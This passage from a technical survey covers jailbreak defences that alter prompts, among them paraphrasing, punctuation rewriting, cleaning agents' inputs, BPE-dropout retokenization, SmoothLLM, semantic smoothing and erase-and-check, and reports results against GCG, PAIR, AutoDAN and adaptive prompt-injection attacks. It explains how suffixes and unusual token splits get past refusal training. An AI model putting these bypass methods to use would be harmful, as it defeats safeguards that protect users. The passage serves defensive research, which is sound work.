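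The attacker can fall back on trial and error, running each candidate suffix through both models, but this takes a lot of computation. The original attack used 513,000 model evaluations. If each one needed a fresh paraphrase of up to 100 tokens, generated one at a time, the total would rise to roughly 50 million steps. Averaging over several paraphrases to smooth out the randomness would raise it further.

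An attack is harder still if the paraphraser is a closed model with a secret instruction, because the attacker has to practise on a substitute and hope that the result carries over. Using Llama 2 as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues confirmed that an attacker with full access to it can defeat the defence. They left open whether such an attack would transfer to a paraphraser that the attacker cannot inspect. As with the image defences, failing to find a working attack is weak evidence that none exists.

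### The limit set by the model's own refusals

A simple model explains why paraphrasing worked so differently on Vicuna, Guanaco and Alpaca. Let $a$ be the attack success rate without a defence and $n$ the no-attack rate. Suppose the paraphraser removes the suffix with probability $s$ and otherwise leaves it fully effective. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{paraphrased}} = s\,n + (1-s)\,a \qquad\text{and so}\qquad s = \frac{a - \text{ASR}_{\text{paraphrased}}}{a - n}$$

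For Guanaco this gives $s = (96 - 33)/(96 - 31)$, or about 0.97. The defence success rate gives a very different impression.

| Model and attack | Defence success rate | Estimated $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 94% | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, GCG | 98% | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 7B, stronger GCG | 93% | 0.94 |
| Guanaco, GCG | 66% | 0.97 |
| Alpaca, GCG | 8% | no valid estimate |

Paraphrasing has a much lower defence success rate on Guanaco than on Vicuna, although judged by $s$ it removed the suffix almost every time on both. Even a perfect paraphraser ($s = 1$) only brings the attack success rate down to $n$, because paraphrasing can only restore refusals that the attack had suppressed.

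Alpaca doesn't fit the formula. Its success rate with paraphrasing was 88%, below its no-attack rate of 95%, which no value of $s$ between 0 and 1 can produce. Jain and colleagues found the reason in GPT-3.5, which sometimes recognised a request as harmful and returned a stock apology instead of a paraphrase. Alpaca then received the apology as its prompt. If the paraphraser refuses a share $r$ of the requests, the formula becomes

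$$\text{ASR}_{\text{paraphrased}} = (1-r)\,\big[s\,n + (1-s)\,a\big]$$

and Alpaca's figures imply that $r$ was about 7%. With the same $r$, the estimate of $s$ for Guanaco drops from 0.97 to 0.93. Neither number is precise, because rates measured on around a hundred requests can easily be several percentage points off. The value of $r$ may also be too low. The phrase list counts any answer without a refusal phrase as compliant, and Alpaca's reply to an apology might well contain none.

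A paraphraser that refuses a prompt acts as a detector. This helps because the attacker must then get past the safety training of two models. But the paraphraser can also wrongly refuse a harmless request, which is the main drawback of detectors, and the second model then responds to the refusal instead of the user's request.

For harmful requests with no optimised suffix, $a$ equals $n$, so the formula also predicts that paraphrasing should change nothing. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) used the open model Mistral-7B to paraphrase 300 such requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The success rate on Qwen2.5-7B went from 34.0% to 31.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

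On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 21.7% to 13.7%, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the rewording may not have caused the drop. Bayoumi and colleagues also tested a method that added characters imitating the deletion of the message and then repeated the request word for word. They considered this method useless against jailbreaks, and it had no effect on Qwen, but it lowered the rate on Llama to 12.3%. Perhaps almost any change to the prompt makes this Llama model more cautious.

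Fluent attacks differ because $a$ can be far above $n$. Here $s$ is the probability that the paraphraser discards the story or argument that makes the attack work, and a good paraphraser is supposed to keep it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) rates paraphrasing as only moderately effective for this reason. But readable attacks don't always survive paraphrasing. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it reduced AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 2 from 11% to 1%, perhaps because AutoDAN's readable prompts still depended on particular wordings that the search had found.

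### The cost to ordinary users

Jain and colleagues tested the defence's effect on harmless requests by paraphrasing the instructions in AlpacaEval and comparing the answers. Quality fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Xu and colleagues measured a similar loss of about 14% for Llama 2 on MT-Bench.

Part of the loss occurred because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. The protected model, Vicuna, then received the answer as if the user had written it, and responded by thanking the user for the information. A better paraphraser, or a clearer instruction to paraphrase, would presumably reduce these mistakes.

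Other causes are harder to remove. Some requests depend on their exact wording. If a user asks for the grammatical errors in a sentence, a paraphraser may correct them before the prompt reaches the chatbot. Jain and colleagues also expected larger losses with in-context learning, where the model infers the task from several worked examples in the prompt. Rewording them can destroy the pattern. The 100-token limit is also too low for a pasted contract or a page of source code. With a higher limit, the paraphraser would have to rewrite the whole document and would have more chances to alter something important.

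These drawbacks are a reason to paraphrase only the prompts that a detector flags, as the first version of Bayoumi and colleagues' own defence did. After a classifier scored each prompt, the defence paraphrased the flagged ones and then marked the user's text as data. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 HarmBench requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The researchers dropped the classifier and applied their final defence, which no longer used paraphrasing, to every prompt.

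This is a problem for such a gate in general, but less so for the pairing that Jain and colleagues had in mind. The prompts that the classifier missed were ordinary harmful requests, which paraphrasing does little to stop anyway. Paraphrasing is most useful against GCG suffixes, and a perplexity filter catches those almost every time. Paraphrasing only the prompts that the filter flags would therefore lose little protection against these suffixes, and about nine in ten harmless prompts would reach the model unchanged.

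### A learned rewrite that only adds punctuation

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed rule that rewrites every prompt by inserting punctuation marks at certain points while leaving the user's words in place. The insertion points are fractions of the prompt's length, so the same rule applies to short and long prompts. At each point, the rule adds characters before a token, after it or on both sides. The rule needs no second model, whereas a paraphraser has to generate new text for every prompt.

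The researchers found the rule with genetic programming, a search method that imitates natural selection. The search started from 50 random rules. In each generation it applied every rule to 230 training prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance). It then built the next generation by recombining parts of the lowest-scoring rules and making some random changes, with a small penalty for rules that added too much text. Over 105 generations, this comes to roughly 1.2 million answers. The score ignored harmless prompts, and the researchers relied on a limit on inserted text to protect those.

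They tested the resulting rule on 33 open models and 22 kinds of attack. The average harm score fell from 6.65 to 4.48. The share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%, and the share scoring 2 or less rose from 6.1% to 50.1%. On 1,120 harmless questions from Quora, the average quality score fell about 3%, from 8.62 to 8.35. This is well below the loss in quality from paraphrasing in 2023, although short factual questions like these are an easy test.

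More than a quarter of the answers to attacks still scored 8 or more, so the rule can't protect a chatbot on its own. A low score doesn't always mean the model refused, because the judge also gave 0 to unrelated answers. Some of the improvement may come from the punctuation confusing the models. The same judge guided the search and graded the final results, which could make the rule look more effective than it is. Reš and colleagues did not compare the rule with paraphrasing or with randomly inserted punctuation, so their results don't show that the elaborate search was necessary.

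The largest improvements were on attacks that hide the request in a cipher or surround it with a misleading context. For one cipher attack, the median score fell from 9 to 2. An attack based on random search resisted best, with a median score still at 8. This pattern is surprising given what paraphrasing does to GCG, which also optimises its prompts. Reš and colleagues suggest that an attacker can re-optimise such a suffix against small changes, but they tested only fixed prompts, so this can't explain the result. A likelier reason is that a few insertions leave long stretches of the optimised text intact, while a paraphraser discards all of it. Reš and colleagues did not test attackers who know the rule, and they claim no robustness against them.

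### Cleaning the text that an agent reads

Most recent work on rewriting defences concerns prompt injections aimed at AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. Agents read much text that their users did not write.

When an agent reads text from outside, a rewriting defence can delete any instructions in that text without deciding whether they are harmful, because the user's request reaches the agent separately and the outside text should mostly contain information. Rewriting lacks this advantage against jailbreaks, where the user's message is itself the harmful request and deleting its instructions would leave nothing to answer.

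*Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite incoming text and neutralise any instructions in it. Before the rewrite, the system adds dummy instructions to the text. If any of them remain afterwards, the rewrite has not worked properly. A classifier then checks the whole text, and smaller pieces of it, for remaining instructions. The system can repeat the rewrite, and it stops the agent if instructions still remain.

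In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, this defence reduced the success rate of the standard attacks to zero. Walter and colleagues then tried a much stronger attacker, who knew the whole system and used a language model to revise each injection repeatedly. This attacker succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 75% with no defence and 49% against the next best defence tested. Successful attacks took a median of 126 attempts instead of 58. Many of the injections that got through were not phrased as commands, so a defence that looks for commands missed them.

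The same study compared three ways of neutralising an instruction: rephrasing it as a statement, replacing it with a placeholder and deleting it. All three stopped the standard attack completely. Rephrasing interfered most with the user's task. Sometimes the new wording still resembled a command and triggered the classifier, and sometimes it obscured what the user needed from the text. When the defence changed "Please pay the amount" to "Payment can be made", some models failed to complete a payment that the user had asked for. The placeholder preserved the most usefulness under attack.

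A language model that rewrites hostile text can follow the instructions in it. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a small model that can't follow instructions. The model labels each token by whether it belongs to an instruction to an AI system, and the defence deletes those that do, leaving requests addressed to a human reader in place. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 34.7% to 3.5%. Without an attack, the agent completed 77% of its tasks with the defence and 69% without it. A conventional detector that blocked the agent whenever it suspected an injection stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 7% of its tasks.

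The 15% that Walter and colleagues report is more informative than the lower figures from fixed attacks. The standard AgentDojo attack always uses the same template, and *SPILLWAY* (2026), another cleaning defence, includes a rule to detect it. Blocking a known template is weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who writes something new. Some tests also omit optimised attacks. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to strip injected instructions, which reduced attack success from over 40% to about 2% on average, with a loss of about 1% in usefulness. They did not test GCG and its variants, the attacks that paraphrasing was first meant to stop, because these are harder to mount against the closed models they mainly wanted to protect.

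## Retokenization: the same text split into different tokens

Retokenization keeps every letter of the prompt and changes only how the tokenizer divides the text. An adversarial suffix fitted to one exact sequence of tokens may then stop working, while ordinary sentences should still make sense. This is a milder intervention than paraphrasing, which removes the suffix by replacing the user's words and sometimes changes what an honest user asked. Jain and colleagues tested retokenization alongside the perplexity filter and paraphrasing in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

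### Byte-pair encoding

Most current language models use a tokenizer built with byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build one, a program starts with single characters as its only tokens. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, joins the two into a new token and adds it to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. It also records the merges in order, and earlier merges have higher priority.

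To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits each word into characters and keeps applying the highest-priority merge that fits, until none does. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, show the steps for the word "unrelated":

| Merge | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | u · n · r · e · l · a · t · e · d |
| r + e | u · n · re · l · a · t · e · d |
| a + t | u · n · re · l · at · e · d |
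| e + d | u · n · re · l · at · ed |
| u + n | un · re · l · at · ed |
| at + ed | un · re · l · ated |
| re + l | un · rel · ated |
| rel + ated | un · related |
| un + related | unrelated |

This procedure is deterministic, so a given word always produces the same tokens. But the same vocabulary allows other splits, such as "un" followed by "related", and the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. During training, a model normally sees only the standard split.

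### Skipping merges at random

BPE-dropout modifies this procedure by discarding each available merge with probability $p$ before each step. The tokenizer then applies the highest-priority merge that remains. A discarded merge can return at the next step, but the process ends if no merges remain. Setting $p = 0$ gives the standard split, and $p = 1$ gives single characters. Provilkov and colleagues show "unrelated" split as "un · rel · ated", "un · relat · ed" and "u · n · relate · d".

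Suppose the tokenizer has built "study" and "ing", and the only merge left would join them into "studying". At $p = 0.4$, it skips that merge 40% of the time, and the model then receives two tokens instead of one.

Provilkov and colleagues designed the method to train translation systems on several splits of each word. They usually set $p$ to 0.1, which made the tokenized text about 1.25 times longer, and switched the method off after training. Jain and colleagues instead applied BPE-dropout to the prompts of finished chat models that had not been trained with it.

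One of their examples is a request for instructions on counterfeiting money, followed by a suffix. The request alone grows from 19 tokens to 35 at $p = 0.4$, and to more than 60 at $p = 0.8$. With standard tokenization, Vicuna complied. At 0.4 it refused, and at 0.8 it apologised and asked what the user meant. The phrase list used to score these tests would count both later replies as refusals, although at 0.8 the model had apparently just failed to understand the request.

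### Results against GCG

Jain and colleagues tried values of $p$ from 0 to 0.8 and averaged four runs at each, because the splits are random. They tested Vicuna and Guanaco again, and added Falcon because it uses a different vocabulary. The best value of $p$ for Vicuna and Guanaco was 0.4.

| Model | GCG suffix, standard tokens | GCG suffix, $p = 0.4$ | No attack, standard tokens | No attack, $p = 0.4$ |
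|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

On Falcon, the defence had no successful attack to stop, because the suffix had made the model slightly less compliant than it was with plain requests. Breaking up the suffix seems only to have removed that small effect, so the rise does not show that the defence failed.

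On Vicuna and Guanaco the attack still worked about half the time, whereas paraphrasing had brought both models back almost to their no-attack rates. The formula from the previous section makes the comparison clearer, provided that $n$ is now the no-attack rate under retokenization. The estimated share of prompts in which the defence disabled the suffix is

$$s_{\text{Vicuna}} = \frac{79 - 52}{79 - 11} \approx 0.40 \qquad s_{\text{Guanaco}} = \frac{95 - 52}{95 - 33} \approx 0.69$$

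For paraphrasing, the estimates were 1.00 and 0.97.

This is surprising, because the original tokens hardly ever reach the model unbroken. Whatever route the tokenizer takes to a token of several characters, the last step joins two pieces, and it skips that step with probability $p$. Each such token therefore survives with a probability of at most $1 - p$. For a suffix of 20 of them at $p = 0.4$,

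$$P(\text{suffix intact}) \le 0.6^{20} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one prompt in 27,000. Since the attack succeeded on half of the prompts, a suffix evidently doesn't need all of its tokens intact. A paraphraser discards the suffix, but retokenization leaves every character of it in the prompt, and a model that can piece broken words back together can presumably recover part of the suffix's effect too.

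Jain and colleagues also tried a suffix designed to withstand splitting. At $p = 0.4$ it succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna and 50% on Guanaco, no better than the ordinary suffix.

Retokenization remains a standard baseline for newer defences. Xu, Jiang and colleagues included it in their tests on six attacks, and *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) used it with $p = 0.2$, citing the 2023 paper for that value. This setting is weaker than the one that worked best in 2023, so a poor result may understate what the method can do.

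### The cost to ordinary users

At $p = 0.4$, Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's fell from 53.2% to 48.9%. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. These are relative losses of about 12% and 8%. Paraphrasing caused a similar loss on Vicuna and a larger one on Guanaco. Retokenization also lengthens the input, which takes more computation and fills more of the context window, the number of tokens the model can process at once. This hardly matters for a one-line question, but a document that nearly fills the window would no longer fit.

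Newer models handle broken tokens better than one might expect. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, with the text split at random or into single characters.

| Model | Performance kept, random splits | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

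The model with the best ordinary scores also lost the least on average, but losses varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, random splits lowered Qwen's score by 6 points and OLMo's by 23. When Zheng and colleagues varied the dropout rate, finer splits generally gave worse results.

In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B could correctly repeat a word split into unusual tokens 92% of the time. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair, one misspelled and the other spelled correctly but split into unusual tokens, it was right only 56% of the time, little better than guessing. The model recognises the split word but seems to treat it as a typing error.

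Much of this tolerance comes from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. A raw model given split text tends to continue in the same apparently misspelled style and soon produces nonsense, whereas a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) followed OLMo-2 through training and found that its performance on split programming tasks improved gradually, then jumped when chat training began.

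Some splits do far more damage than others. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tried 526 single splits in 20 short sentences and measured how each changed the probability that the raw OLMo-2 model gave to a fixed continuation. The typical split lowered it by about 10%, and nearly four in ten raised it. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in one sentence made the continuation more than 50 times less probable. With random retokenization, a user occasionally gets a bad split like this and may get a good answer by sending the same message again.

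The performance loss from retokenization also depends on the user's language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that with unusual splits Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its performance, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. The losses were larger in languages that the standard tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. A defence that splits every prompt would therefore reduce performance most for speakers of those languages.

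### Refusal under unfamiliar splits

The more worrying side effect in the 2023 tests was that Vicuna answered plain harmful requests more often after BPE-dropout split them, 11% of the time instead of 6%. Guanaco's rate also rose, and at higher $p$ it was about the same with the suffix as without it. Jain and colleagues checked answers by hand and found them coherent. They suggested that refusal training had taught the models to refuse harmful requests only when they were split into the standard tokens. The evidence for this was weak at the time, since Vicuna's rate rose by only five percentage points and Falcon's fell.

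Later work supports their explanation. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (*Adversarial Tokenization*, 2025) showed that models can understand a harmful request split into unusual tokens yet fail to refuse it. An attacker with direct control over the tokens can exploit this. They attribute the failure to the difference in scale between two stages of training. A model is first trained on an enormous amount of text, in which fragments of words appear in many contexts, so it learns what unusual splits mean. Later safety training uses far less data, nearly all of it in standard tokens.

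Geh and colleagues recommend converting all input back to standard tokens, or accepting only text, not raw tokens. A hosted chatbot that does this blocks the attack, but someone running an open model on their own computer can skip the step. The retokenization defence does the opposite, converting every prompt, including harmful ones, into nonstandard tokens, which make refusals less reliable.

Wolf and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo-2-7B plain harmful requests in standard tokens, and a judge model rated none of its answers unsafe. When they split the requests randomly, adding 21 to 40 tokens to each, the judge rated 22.8% of the answers unsafe. That is more splitting than in the counterfeiting example at $p = 0.4$, which added 16 tokens, but less than at $p = 0.8$. The true rate is probably lower, because in a hand check of answers the judge had called unsafe, only about 70% were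 harmful.

They also looked for the cause inside the model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal activity just before it answers. The probe recognised every harmful prompt in standard tokens but only 60% of those with heavy random splits. The accuracy of a second probe, which sorted the harmful prompts into six topics, fell from 76% to 57%, while always guessing the most common topic would have scored 35%. So the model's internal activity still indicated the topic fairly well, but the signal that normally leads to a refusal had become much weaker.

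The refusal mechanism still seems to work. Wolf and colleagues took 80 prompts whose unusual tokens had produced unsafe answers, and added the missing signal to the model's activity. The model then refused 79% of them. The same change also made it refuse 55% of harmless prompts, so it could not serve as a defence.

### Training refusals on split text

In 2023, Jain and colleagues proposed using BPE-dropout during fine-tuning so that a model learns to refuse harmful requests however the tokenizer splits them. For some time, researchers tested only whether such training helped models understand differently split text, not whether it helped them refuse harmful requests. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), Steger, Li and colleagues found that random splits cut the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8%, and that fine-tuning on randomly split text made its accuracy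 almost independent of the splits. Ghosh and Jyothi found that fine-tuning on several splits of English text alone also helped in other languages.

Wolf and colleagues tested refusals in November 2026, with a different way of choosing the splits. Their main method uses two copies of the same model. The first copy stays fixed, reads a prompt in standard tokens $t_c$ and writes an answer $y$. The second copy reads the same prompt in randomly chosen tokens $t_i$, and training pushes its predictions for each token of that answer towards those of the first copy:

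$$D(t_c, t_i) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_{\text{fixed}}(\cdot \mid t_c, y_{<j}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid t_i, y_{<j})\Big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. This training needs no hand-written refusals, because the fixed copy already refuses harmful requests in standard tokens. The second copy learns to refuse them when the text is split differently.

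The method splits only the prompt and keeps the answer in standard tokens. Wolf and colleagues proved that this leaves the best attainable model unchanged, because the split carries no information about what the answer should be. Splitting the answers as well teaches the model to write in non-standard tokens, which made up 92% of the tokens it produced in one such run.

The researchers tested the trained models on 200 requests held out of training, using an attack that searches for harmful splits. They also counted refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

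| Training of OLMo-2-7B | Attack success rate | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 6.5% |
| Matching the fixed copy, standard tokens only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Matching the fixed copy, split prompts | 2% | 6.8% |
| Matching the fixed copy, split harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on split prompts | 2% | 23.5% |

The method in the last row is closest to the 2023 proposal, since it trains on ready-made answers and refusals. It stopped the attack equally well but reduced general ability more. Its 23.5% rate of unnecessary refusals comes from a single run, and two repeats gave 9% and 11%.

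The training set needs harmful prompts. Training on harmless ones alone made the model's internal activity much more similar across splits but hardly improved its refusals. But a model trained only on harmful prompts refused nearly half of ordinary instructions. The splits also have to produce many more tokens. The successful runs made prompts 3.6 times longer on average, and when Wolf and colleagues used splits that lengthened them by only 28%, the attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time. BPE-dropout at $p = 0.1$, the usual setting for training, lengthens text by about as much as those milder splits, so it would probably be too weak.

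The main method had worse side effects on smaller models. It lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions by about 5 percentage points for OLMo-2-7B and about 22 for Llama-3.2-3B. The smaller model also refused 19% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 6%. Training made the OLMo model much better at refusing misspelled harmful requests, even though the training included no misspellings. This fits the finding by Zheng and colleagues that models mistake split words for misspelled ones.

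The training did not reliably protect against adversarial suffixes. After the main training, the success rate of BEAST, another method that searches for a suffix, rose from 66% to 82% on OLMo. It also rose on Gemma-3-4B but fell on Llama. A variant of the training that matches the two copies' internal activity at the end of the prompt lowered BEAST's success rate on all three models, but it also lowered Gemma's score on the school mathematics problems by 54 percentage points.

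Wolf and colleagues left incoming prompts in standard tokens for these suffix tests. Nobody has yet shown how well random retokenization stops a suffix when the model has been trained to refuse requests split into nonstandard tokens. The two defences may partly work against each other, because retokenization can disable a suffix only if the model responds differently to different splits of the same text, and this training teaches it to respond the same way.

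## Altering the prompt in order to detect an attack

Paraphrasing and retokenization change a prompt once, and the user gets the model's answer to the changed prompt. Some other defences change the prompt and use the effect to judge whether it is an attack. The original idea was that a small change usually breaks an adversarial suffix but leaves a plain request readable. If a model answers a prompt but refuses slightly altered copies of it, the prompt is probably an attack.

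### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted this idea from randomized smoothing, which protects an image classifier by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking the most common label. Their version for text has four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. Change a share $q$ of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Have the model answer every copy, and judge whether each answer is a jailbreak.
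4. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority. A tie counts as safe.

The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the location of any suffix is unknown. Swaps replace scattered characters, insertions add new ones, and patches replace a run of neighbouring characters.

SmoothLLM never adds a refusal. The user gets one of the model's own refusals if it refuses most of the copies of the prompt, or a harmful answer if most of the answers are harmful. In the tests against GCG, the judge was a list of refusal phrases, so the vote showed only whether the model had refused most copies. A judge that reliably recognised harm would make the copies unnecessary, since the operator could apply it to a single ordinary answer and block that answer if it was harmful.

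Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. Robey and colleagues' main results use the best combination of $N$ and $q$ they tried, but a test with ten copies and $q$ fixed at 5% gave similar figures. In that test, GCG's success rate fell from 58% to 1% on Vicuna and from 34% to 1% on GPT-3.5.

A perplexity filter also cut GCG's success rate to 1% on both models in that test, without generating any extra answers. SmoothLLM had a clearer advantage against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent. Averaged over four models, PAIR's success rate fell from 53% to 21% with SmoothLLM and to 36% with the filter. SmoothLLM reduced the rate from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 but only from 82% to 47% on Vicuna.

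SmoothLLM needs $N$ answers for every prompt. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG uses about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, while the defence rarely needs more than 20. This comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because an attacker can reuse a suffix but the operator must generate the extra answers for every prompt, including harmless ones. The user's wait need not grow as fast as the computation, because the model can process the copies together. On one graphics processor, two copies took 3.7 seconds and ten took 4.2.

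The defence also damages ordinary users' prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches and 64.3% with swaps, using 20 copies and $q$ at 5%. A larger $q$ does more damage, and at 20% the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, which counted as a successful jailbreak under the phrase list.

### What the vote adds

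Suppose each altered copy has a probability $\alpha$ of getting a safe answer, independently of the others. The probability that the vote is safe is then

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sum_{s \ge N/2} C(N,s)\,\alpha^{s}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-s}$$

where $s$ is the number of safe answers and $C(N,s)$ is the number of ways to choose $s$ copies out of $N$.

With ten copies, five safe answers are enough.

| Probability that one copy is safe | Probability that a vote of ten is safe |
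|---|---|
| 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 99.4% |

Voting over ten altered copies is safer than using one if each copy has more than about a 42% chance of producing a safe response, and less safe below that. The threshold is below 50% because ties count as safe. With two copies, one refusal is enough, which helps explain why just two copies with 10% of characters swapped cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 14%.

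The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and averaging $\alpha$ over many prompts can be misleading. If every attack prompt has an $\alpha$ of 0.8, a vote over ten altered copies stops nearly all of them. But if 80% of the prompts always fail once altered and the other 20% always work, the average is the same and the vote lets 20% through, however many copies it uses.

### The guarantee and its assumption

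Robey and colleagues derived a guarantee by assuming that a suffix is *$k$-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix change. The probability $\alpha$ is then the chance that the random changes hit the suffix at least $k$ times. For a prompt of $m$ characters, a suffix of $m_S$ characters and $M$ swaps,

$$\alpha = \sum_{i=k}^{M} \frac{C(m_S,\,i)\; C(m-m_S,\,M-i)}{C(m,\,M)}$$

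This ignores the small chance that a replacement character is the same as the old one. (The 2023 paper has $C(M,i)$ as the first factor, apparently by mistake.)

The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which 96 were suffix. Altering 5% of the prompt means eight swaps. If five changes to the suffix are enough to break it, $\alpha$ is about 53%, and a vote of ten is safe 69% of the time. Altering 10% of the prompt raises $\alpha$ to 99%, and the vote is almost certain to be safe.

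The result depends entirely on the assumption, which concerns the attack and not the defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it and found that attacks weaken gradually as more characters change. For GCG with swaps on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

$$\text{ASR}(i) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013$$

where $i$ is the number of suffix characters changed. Six changes reduce the success rate to about 4%, but no number of changes takes it below 1.3%. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher, as one would expect of an attack that works through its meaning.

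They therefore proposed the weaker assumption that once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed, the attack still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This multiplies the formula for $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. An operator can estimate $\varepsilon$ from tests, but those tests average over many suffixes, and the vote depends on the assumption holding for each one. If the remaining 1.3% comes from a few suffixes that are unusually resistant to character changes, adding copies will not stop them.

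An attacker could also search for suffixes that survive perturbation. GCG can't compute gradients through SmoothLLM, so Robey and colleagues ran it against a substitute that smooths over tokens instead of characters. The resulting suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. This result is mildly reassuring, but the experiment covers only one way of adapting the attack.

### Semantic smoothing

Random characters make ordinary prompts harder to understand, so *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with rewrites meant to keep the meaning. The model itself rewrites each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways: paraphrasing, summarising or translating it, correcting its spelling, changing the verb tense, substituting synonyms or reformatting the text. The model then answers the copies, and the vote works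 as in SmoothLLM. A small policy network can choose which rewrites to use for each prompt.

Ji and colleagues prepared attacks for 50 harmful requests against undefended models, then tried them on defended ones. These are the attack success rates on Vicuna-13B, with the share of formatting and similar instructions that the model followed in harmless prompts:

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed |
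|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| One paraphrase | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Vote, network chooses rewrites | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |

Voting over paraphrases stopped no more of the fluent attacks than a single paraphrase did. We would expect this if the same prompts still work after every paraphrase, though the comparison isn't exact because a separate model wrote the single paraphrases. Summaries worked better, probably because a summary can leave out the fictional setting that makes a PAIR prompt persuasive. They also left out details that honest users wanted.

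The policy network largely avoids this trade-off. It tends to choose summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling or tense changes for harmless prompts, so in effect it sorts prompts by how suspicious they are before changing them. It was trained on other GCG and PAIR prompts and other prompts from the same instruction-following test, which favours it in those columns, but not on AutoDAN prompts. When Ji and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the defended Vicuna, the attack succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 76% without a defence.

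They also found that GCG suffixes are less meaningless than they look. When paraphrasing prompts, Vicuna dropped the suffix entirely in only 17 of 100 cases. In the others, it turned the suffix into a readable instruction, often about the format or tone of the answer. People who saw one of Vicuna's answers and two such paraphrases picked the paraphrase that matched the answer 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A paraphraser may therefore preserve some of what a suffix conveys to the model, even when it discards the exact tokens.

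Semantic smoothing has no formal guarantee, because measuring how far a paraphrase has moved from the original is not as simple as counting changed characters.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed erase-and-check, a defence whose guarantee does not require the attack to be fragile. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the defence blocks the prompt.

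Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of 15 tokens and $d$ is 20. After 15 deletions, the filter sees exactly the plain request. The defence must therefore catch the attack if the filter would flag that request on its own. It makes no difference how the attacker found the suffix or whether they knew about the defence. For a harmful request $P$ and any suffix $u$ of at most $d$ tokens,

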